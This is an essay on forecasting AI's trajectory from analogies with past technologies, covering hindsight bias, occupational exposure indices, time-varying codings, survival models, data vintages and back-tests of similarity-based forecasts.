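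Psychologists call the general tendency hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember being more confident than they had been about the things they believed had happened. Asking coders to forget the last ten years is therefore unlikely to work.

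It helps to have coders rate the AI of 2015 from documents written in 2015, such as product manuals, prices and test results, and cite the document behind each value. The political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out that V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the facts behind them. She proposes a pilot in which a language model gathers referenced background for each country and year, and experts then check and rank it. A critic of a rating could then dispute a fact instead of guessing what the expert had in mind. Hindsight can still affect the ratings, because someone compiling the documents in 2026 will naturally pick the ones that turned out to matter.

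Some attributes need this protection much less than others. Hindsight can greatly change how someone rates a technology's destructive potential, but it has little effect on the price they record for a million tokens in 2022.

### Ratings of the jobs AI can do

The closest thing to a repeated coding of AI is a series of attempts to rate which jobs it affects. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Low-paid jobs looked most at risk in the 2013 study, while better-paid jobs tended to look more exposed in the 2023 one. *The atomic structure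 of work* (2026) compares the two sources and refers in its title to a "decade-scale polar inversion".

Stricter raters can't explain a reversal like this, because they would lower every job's score but leave the order of the jobs much the same. The technology did change, with the most striking progress in writing and programming, which well-paid people do for a living. But the question also changed. Frey and Osborne asked about replacement by any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues asked about time saved by language models. To learn how much of the reversal came from the technology, someone would have to ask the same raters one of these questions about the systems of both years.

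The nearest approach to that is recent and only partial. Eloundou and colleagues separated tasks that a language model could speed up directly from tasks that would also need extra software built around the model. Their exposure score can be written as

exposure = D + w · S

where D is the share of a job's tasks in the direct group, S is the share that needs extra software, and w is the credit given to software that may not exist yet. They reported results for w at 0, 0.5 and 1. For a job with D at 20 percent and S at 40 percent, exposure is 20, 40 or 60 percent.

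In November 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?* had seven language models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks by one set of rules. It differed most from the dominant 2023 benchmark, presumably the ratings discussed here, in its choice of w, which no data can settle. With the benchmark's value of w, and after calibration against the users of one AI platform, the new index counted fewer exposed workers than the benchmark. It counted more when it included only direct exposure.

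If developers have built some of the missing software since 2023, that could explain the higher count but not the lower one. If they had built all of it for the job above, D would rise to 60 percent and S would fall to zero. Exposure would triple at w = 0, rise from 40 to 60 percent at w = 0.5, and stay the same at w = 1. New software alone therefore can't lower exposure at any value of w. The lower count must have another cause, such as the calibration or newer raters that are stricter about tasks that need extra software. Having the same seven models rate the AI of early 2023 under the same rules would help separate the effect of the raters from that of the technology.

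The seven language models have an unusual advantage as coders because their weights are published, so anyone can run the same raters, with the same standards, in 2030. Their training data will not cover the systems of 2030, so someone will have to describe those systems to them, as in a vignette. An older model could also rate the AI of its own day without hindsight. However, fixed raters are not necessarily good ones, and their answers still depend on how researchers set up the rating. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, giving the models more context and calibrating their answers both moved exposure towards better-paid occupations.

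Another way to keep standards constant is to collect the human judgements only once. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) describe an index that links ten applications of AI, such as language modelling, to 52 human abilities. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's exposure then depends on how important and prevalent each ability is in the work. The links don't have to change when AI improves. Engberg and colleagues built a similar index with yearly values, in which measured progress in each field of AI moves the scores. Changes in these scores from year to year can't come from people changing their idea of "exposed". But the links can become outdated. For example, if people judged how language modelling relates to deductive reasoning when models could barely finish a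 paragraph, their judgement may be wrong for models that write software.

Old ratings also stay in use long after the AI they describe is gone. In November 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) still compared AI exposure with working conditions using GPT-4's ratings from 2023, alongside newer data that Anthropic had derived from its users' conversations in August and November 2025. Using both is sensible, because if they agree, the result doesn't depend on one date. A paper that used only the older ratings would have a recent coding date but describe AI as it was three and a half years earlier.

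### How a codebook for weapons handles change

A codebook for past technologies faces the same difficulty, because weapons change too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states limit some weapons by treaty and not others. They rate 24 technologies, which range from firearms to cyber weapons but do not include AI, on two attributes. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

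Their coders first write a timeline for the technology and mark any important changes in its character, production or use. They then rate each phase by the same criteria. A new phase gets its own entry only if a rating changes. Air defence improved enormously between 1940 and 2020, from radar guiding fighter planes to missiles that shoot down other missiles, but it has one entry because both ratings stayed the same.

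The 24 technologies have 29 entries because five of them (rockets, space technology, biotechnology, firearms and drones) have two each. The other 19 kept the same high or low ratings throughout their recorded history. This stability is partly due to the scale, which registers only changes large enough to move a rating between high and low. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that every improvement in AI requires a new coding.

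Rockets show how to separate a change in the technology from a change in the people watching it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. They did agree on limits in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, since space rockets grew larger and kept using liquid fuel while the military moved its missiles into underground silos. Another possible explanation is that American satellites had improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributes the difference to the physical designs and launch facilities, not to better cameras.

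The estimate dates from 1971, so its writers could not have known which treaties would follow. That makes it better evidence than a modern expert's recollection. Hindsight can still affect where coders end a phase. Vaynman and Volpe split rockets into phases at 1970, knowing that the talks before then had failed and the later ones had succeeded. A second coder who saw only the intelligence estimates, and nothing about the negotiations, could check whether 1970 is the right dividing line.

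## Representing a description that changes over time

Vaynman and Volpe's coders open a new entry when a rating changes, which works well for the past. A forecaster also has to allow for future changes. She can keep one dated coding and update it, spread probability over several codings, write down a coding for each future year, or give less weight to the attributes that keep changing. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI can get quite different numbers if they choose different methods.

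In the example with nuclear weapons, civilian aircraft, vaccines and the internet, when k is 3, the chance that AI stays with a few producers is 5 percent if AI's fixed cost is low and 95 percent if it is high.

### One dated coding, renewed when it goes stale

The simplest record holds one current value for each attribute, along with the target system, the coding date, the reference date and the evidence. The forecaster enters the current values into the similarity formula and recalculates whenever the coder updates one. This takes little work, and a critic can trace a change in the forecast to the entry that caused it.

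However, the record contains nothing about where AI is heading. Suppose the file has "low" for fixed cost, so the forecast is 5 percent. The forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the cost will be high by the time it matters for her question, in which case a later renewal would raise the forecast to 95 percent. The average of her possible later forecasts is 77 percent, and she has no good reason to wait for the renewal before forecasting that. If she can predict the direction of her next revision, her current forecast leaves out something she knows.

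Renewals can also make the forecast jump by much more than the technology has changed. If the threshold for a high cost is $50 million, a rise in the cost of entry from $49 million to $51 million moves the forecast from 5 to 95 percent. A finer scale makes the jump smaller. If the coder rates cost from 0 to 1 and the value moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the forecast rises only from 43 to 57 percent.

### Probabilities over alternative codings

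A forecaster who is unsure of a value can list the possible codings and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. She runs the formula once for each coding and then averages the forecasts, using the probabilities as weights. With an 80 percent chance that AI's fixed cost is high,

0.8 × 95.3 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 77.2 percent

One shortcut is to average the codings before applying the formula. An 80 percent chance of 1 and a 20 percent chance of 0 average to 0.8, and the formula works with 0.8 as well as with 1. AI is then 0.2 away from nuclear weapons and aircraft on fixed cost and 0.8 away from vaccines and the internet, and the forecast is 86 percent.

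The two figures differ because the forecast does not rise in a straight line as the coding of fixed cost goes from 0 to 1. It starts at 5 percent, climbs slowly to 14 percent at 0.2, passes 50 percent in the middle, and reaches 86 percent at 0.8, where a straight line from 5 to 95 percent would be at 77 percent. The forecast flattens out near the top because an analogue with almost no weight left can't lose much more.

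The forecaster who is 80 percent sure that the cost is high should give the event a 77 percent chance. If she makes a hundred forecasts in this position and the formula is sound, the cost will be high in about 80 of them, and the event will happen in 76 of those. In the other 20 the cost will be low, and the event will happen in 1. That makes 77 in total, so a forecaster who said 86 percent every time would be too confident.

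The 86 percent figure is instead what to expect from a technology whose fixed cost is known to be four fifths of the way up the scale. It is reasonable to use if cost is a matter of degree and the coder is sure of the level. A reader who sees only "0.8" in the file can't tell whether it is a level or a probability, so the coder should write either "level 0.8" or "80 percent chance of 1".

The size of the gap depends on k.

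| k | Forecast if cost is low | Forecast if cost is high | Average of the two forecasts (80% chance of high) | Forecast from the average coding of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 80% | 97% |

At k = 1 hardly anyone would notice the mistake. At k = 6 the shortcut gives a probability close to 1, although the forecaster still thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has the cost wrong. Averaging the forecasts gives about 80 percent however large k is, because the event depends on the cost being high, and she is only 80 percent sure that it is.

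A coder might write "0.8" as a compromise between the cost of building AI and the cost of using it, rather than as a level or a probability. Those are two target systems, so she should split the entry in two.

Probabilities over codings get harder to manage as the list of attributes grows. Eight binary attributes have 256 possible combinations, and the forecaster can multiply separate probabilities only if the attributes are independent. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance to a high fixed cost and a 30 percent chance to a small civilian role. Multiplying gives a 24 percent chance of both. But if she thinks governments would take over AI only because companies could no longer afford it, the chance of both is 30 percent. She will probably pick a handful of combinations that make sense together. The probabilities are still her opinion, and putting them in a table can make them look better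 founded than they are.

### A path of codings, year by year

For an event that could happen in any of several years, the forecaster can write down a coding for each year up to the question date. She uses each year's coding to estimate the chance that the event happens in that year if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens at some point is 1 minus the chance that it never does:

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)...

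Here h₁ is the chance in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second, and so on. Suppose the event is the first cyberattack by AI that blacks out a large city, and the chances over three years are 2, 4 and 8 percent because the systems become more autonomous each year. The probability that the event doesn't happen is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.866, so the forecast is 13.4 percent. If the forecaster uses the first year's coding for all three years, the chance is 2 percent each year and the forecast is 5.9 percent. Using the third year's coding for all three years gives 22.1 percent.

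The total is 13.4 percent whether the yearly chances are 2, 4 and 8 percent or 8, 4 and 2 percent, and a constant 4.7 percent a year gives the same total to within a tenth of a point. But the order affects when the danger comes. On the rising path, more than half of the 13.4 percent falls in the third year, so a government with two years of work to do on its power grid would finish before most of the danger.

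Medical statisticians solved a similar problem long ago with survival models, which estimate how the risk of an event, such as death, depends on measurements of each patient. Some measurements change during a study, as blood pressure does, and statisticians call them time-varying covariates. In the model that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972, the rate at which the event occurs is a baseline multiplied by a factor that depends on the measurements:

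rate(t) = baseline(t) × exp(b × x(t))

If x is a coding of autonomy that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 over three years, the baseline is a constant 2 percent a year and b is 0.69, each step doubles the rate, which gives the 2, 4 and 8 percent of the example. (Rates and yearly chances are almost the same when both are small.)

To fit such a model, researchers divide each patient's history into periods and give each period its own row, which records the measurements at that time and whether the event occurred. A forecaster can do the same with past technologies, giving nuclear weapons one row for 1950, another for 1951, and so on until the event occurs or the record stops. The similarity formula stays the same, but it uses technology-years instead of technologies and gives the chance of the event in a single year. Technologies too young to have a full history still contribute the years they have. However,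 fifty rows for nuclear weapons provide much less evidence than fifty independent cases, because the same treaties and governments affected most of them.

The rows also help prevent a well-known mistake. Some early studies of heart transplants compared recipients with patients who had not received a new heart. Recipients had to live long enough for a donor to be found, so the operation looked better than it was. A coder who gives the internet its commercial values for every year since 1975 makes a similar error, because she applies those values to years when the network was a military project.

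A survival model can show how risk changed with autonomy in the past, but the forecaster has to supply AI's future autonomy, usually by extending a trend. Small errors in the trend compound. A chance that starts at 2 percent and doubles every year would reach 128 percent in the seventh year, so the doubling must stop before then, and the forecast depends heavily on when it stops.

Uncertainty about the path brings back the averaging problem. Suppose the forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will never be capable of such an attack, so the yearly chance is zero, and that it already is, so the chance is 20 percent a year. The chance over ten years is 0 in the first case and 89 percent in the second, which gives a forecast of 45 percent. If she averages the yearly chances first, she gets 10 percent a year and 65 percent over the decade. She should calculate the ten-year chance for each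 path before averaging.

Paths also suit events that happen once, such as a first blackout or a first treaty, better than conditions that can change back and forth, such as whether AI is confined to a few producers. Multiplying yearly chances makes no sense for such a condition. The forecaster instead needs the coding for the years that determine whether it holds on the question date.

### Dropping or down-weighting what drifts

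If an attribute's value keeps changing, the forecaster can give the attribute less influence or leave it out. She assigns each attribute a weight and multiplies each difference by its weight before adding the differences up. A weight of 1 leaves the attribute's influence unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it.

In the example, with AI's fixed cost coded as high, the forecast is 95 percent when the weight on cost is 1, 82 percent at 0.5, 68 percent at 0.25, and 50 percent at 0. This suggests reducing a coding's weight as it gets older. If the weight halves every year, the forecast gradually returns towards the plain share of analogues in which the event occurred, which is where it should be when nobody knows the attribute's value any more.

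Leaving out an attribute because it drifts is risky, since it may be the one that matters, as fixed cost is in the example. Without fixed cost, the forecaster gets 50 percent whatever she believes about cost.

Down-weighting also confuses uncertainty about an attribute's value with irrelevance to the outcome. A low weight should mean that the attribute has little to do with the outcome, but here it means that the coder is unsure of the value. In a single case, the forecaster can choose a weight that gives the same forecast as using probabilities. A weight of about 0.41 gives 77 percent, as does an 80 percent chance of high cost. But she could find that weight only by doing the calculation with probabilities first, and a different set of analogues would need a different weight. Dropping an attribute is more defensible when the histories of the past technologies don't record it, or when the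 question date is so far off that every value is equally likely.

### When to recode

Constant recoding takes a lot of work and picks up noise, while recoding on a fixed date each year can miss a sudden change. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend following several leading indicators in real time, which is closer to what quantitative traders do than to what technology forecasters have done.

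The forecaster can flip each attribute's value to see whether the forecast changes, then have the coder re-rate only the attributes that change it, such as fixed cost in the example.

For attributes that drift steadily, she can work out the next check from the speed of the drift and the distance to the threshold:

time to threshold = ln(current value / threshold) / ln(yearly factor)

In the earlier case, a system costs $100 million to match, the cost falls to a third each year, and the threshold is $50 million. The cost reaches the threshold after ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about eight months. If she checks after four months, she will be checking at about the time the cost reaches the threshold even if it falls twice as fast as she expected.

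Other changes come without warning, and some events should prompt a new rating at once:

- a developer publishes the weights of a model that the coder had rated as expensive to obtain
- a measurement passes a threshold that the coder wrote down in advance
- the test behind a value reaches its ceiling, or the people who run it revise it
- a government changes who may buy chips or build models
- the forecaster changes the event or the question date, which may change the target system

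When a measurement's margin of error spans a threshold, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 and an eight-hour day, a coder could switch between 0 and 1 several times without any change in the model. In such cases, it is better to record a probability than to choose 0 or 1 and keep changing it.

The coder should also enter the new values before anyone reruns the forecast, because recoding only when she dislikes the result will bias the file toward the result she prefers.

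### Keeping the old values

An updated file needs to keep the entries it replaces. Economists learned this from official statistics, which agencies revise for years after first publishing them. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. It later put the rate at more than 8 percent. If a researcher today uses the later figure to test how well a method would have forecast 2009, the method starts from a much deeper slump than the statistics showed at the time.

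Dean Croushore and Tom Stark dealt with this by building a real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which they described in a 2001 paper. For each quarter from late 1965 on, it has the figures that were available to an economist in the middle of that quarter. Each snapshot is called a vintage. Comparing vintages shows how the agency revised the figure for a single quarter. Croushore and Stark found that some published results in macroeconomics depended on which vintage the researchers had used.

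Codings of AI also have vintages, because each has a reference date and a coding date. METR first estimated the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, then revised it to 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026 using more tasks. A coder using a five-hour threshold would have coded the same model 0 in December and 1 in January. Both entries belong in the file, because a reader reproducing a December forecast needs the latest value coded on or before the forecast date.

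### A back-test of the 2015 to 2019 codings

A back-test applies a forecasting method to a past date and compares the results with what happened next. It is fair only if everything the method uses was available on that date, including the codings and the analogues' outcomes. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, follow this rule with company accounts. When they forecast a firm's growth over the next h years from year t, they use data on past firms only from year t − h or earlier, so that each past firm's growth over its own h years was known by year t.

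For AI, a back-test could use the codings from 2015 to 2019 to forecast 2026, in these steps:

1. Set the forecast date at the end of 2019 and take the questions from documents published by then. The open letter of 2015, for instance, predicted that autonomous weapons would reach the black market. Questions written today would lean towards things that surprised people, such as chatbots.
2. Collect the codings made by that date. For cost there are at least four: low in 2015, for the materials of autonomous weapons; falling in 2017, for users of military tools; "potentially significant" in 2018, in Horowitz's article; and low "eventually" in 2019, from Drezner.
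3. Code the past technologies from records up to 2019. With a forecast seven years ahead, the last usable starting year for an analogue is 2012.
4. Choose k, the weights and the thresholds from older cases, before looking at 2026.
5. Score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, and compare the score with that of the plain share of analogues.

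Suppose one question is whether only a few companies will be building frontier models in 2026, and the judges decide that the answer is yes. The four technologies can illustrate how the forecasts would score. The newest coding in the file is Drezner's low cost, which gives a probability of 5 percent and a score of 0.91, where 0 is perfect. Splitting the probability equally between his value and Horowitz's "potentially significant", read as high, gives 50 percent and a score of 0.25. This better score doesn't show that probabilities are better than a single coding, because Drezner was writing about some later date and a careful coder would not have used his value for 2026.

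A few questions about one technology can't settle much because their answers are related. A rise in training costs, for example, would change several at once. The test would need to cover other technologies, with each one forecast from those that came before it. Vaynman and Volpe's list would be a start, but most of its technologies kept the same ratings, so renewed and frozen codings would give the same forecasts for them.

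The path method is even harder to test on this period. Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year path of AI codings in 2019, and hindsight would bias a path reconstructed now toward what happened. The converted codings have a milder form of this problem, because someone in 2026 has to turn the old prose into numbers, and hindsight affects that step as it does back-coding. If researchers filed dated paths now, they could start scoring them in 2027.

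### How accurate forecasts from analogues have been

The best-known evidence that the general approach works is still Green and Armstrong's study of conflicts, in which forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right 28 percent. *Structured analogies for forecasting* compares 97 forecasts made with analogies and 106 made without them. To keep the experts from knowing which conflicts they were judging, Green and Armstrong disguised the ones that had already happened and discarded the answers of anyone who recognised one.

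Green and Armstrong used the outcome of each expert's most similar analogy as the forecast. They also tried four rules that pooled all 210 analogies, three of them weighted by similarity, and these were right only 39 or 40 percent of the time. A similarity-weighted base rate is a pooling rule, and it behaves like the closest-match rule only when k is large. The closest-match rule did six percentage points better, which is weak evidence for a large k, since a gap of that size over eight conflicts could easily be luck.

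Forecasts were right 56 percent of the time when the expert had thought of at least two analogies, and 38 percent when there was only one, though the people who thought of more may also have been better forecasters for other reasons. Years of experience in conflict management made no useful difference. The experts' own predictions, made after they had listed their analogies, were right 42 percent of the time, slightly less often than the mechanical rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the expert was right 25 percent of the time and the rule 45 percent.

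Later tests are smaller. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government schemes in an EU country, a subsidy for students' laptops and free training for parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and twenty listed analogies before making their own forecasts. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The other five met over dinner, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

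| Question | What happened | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Group meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible students who bought a laptop | 87% | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half of them had joined | 3.5 | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Eligible parents who had the training | 52.2% | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Eligible parents who gained the certificate | 31.3% | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
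| Eligible parents who took the broadband offer | 15% | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
| Average | | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

Analogies reduced the average error by 8.4 percent, but only because of the question about weeks. Without that question, the average error is higher with analogies (72 percent) than with unaided judgement (65 percent). Many of these experts recalled one or two analogies for a scheme and others recalled none, so this was a weak test of using them.

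The group meeting did far better, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues credit the pooling of analogies. But there was only one group, its five members all scored high on expertise, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, found the same ranking with 55 "semi-experts" and a disguised space mission: analogies beat unaided judgement, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. Nikolopoulos co-authored that study too, and all its forecasts concerned one project. Litsiou and colleagues also cite an average error reduction of 40 percent over ten comparisons from three studies, compared with 8.4 percent here and 21 percent in the original study of conflicts, so the size of the benefit is unsettled.

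Business research has tested something closer to the similarity formula. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In one, on private-equity investments, using a whole class of comparable cases worked better than using a few that the decision-maker already knew. In the other, on film revenues, forecasts weighted by similarity beat regression models. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment, possibly the same one, in which a private-equity team expected a return of about 50 percent on an investment. After comparing it with others, the team saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This shows the team's optimism, but not which figure was closer to the eventual return.

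The largest test, by Theising and colleagues, used the accounts of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm and year, they picked the past firms closest to it on one measure, such as size or profitability, and used the spread of those firms' later sales growth as the forecast. Of the 27 measures they tried, the change in a firm's operating margin over previous years worked best. Grouping firms by industry, the usual practice, worked worst for forecasts of one, three and five years. They could discover that this obvious way of choosing similar cases was a poor one only because they had about 300,000 observations, and there will never be that many major technologies to compare.

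Their best one-year forecasts were very well calibrated, with the predicted percentiles off by 0.17 percentage points on average. But calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster who gave every firm the same spread, taken from all past firms, could also have scored well if growth rates had stayed stable. The analysts who followed Amazon in 2018 expected growth of 14 to 23 percent. The firms most similar to Amazon seldom grew that fast, and Theising and colleagues thought the analysts should question their optimism. Amazon's sales grew by about 20 percent in 2019. One firm proves little, but the analysts knew things about Amazon that couldn't be seen from its operating margin.

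Two weaknesses of this back-test would also affect one on technologies. Only 48 percent of firms were still in the data after ten years, and the ten-year forecasts leave out the rest. Lists of past technologies have the same gap because coders tend to remember the ones that lasted. Theising and colleagues also respected the dates of the outcomes but took the accounts from a single download in January 2020 instead of using original vintages.

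No published study appears to have tested changing codings of AI, whether as a renewed file, a path or a set of probabilities. In the experiments, experts rated similarity only once, for a situation that then didn't change. The company study comes closest, since each firm gets a new value every year and the forecasts were better over short periods than over long ones. Theising and colleagues didn't compare new values with old ones, but they could do so with their existing data by rerunning the test with each firm's operating margin from five years earlier.
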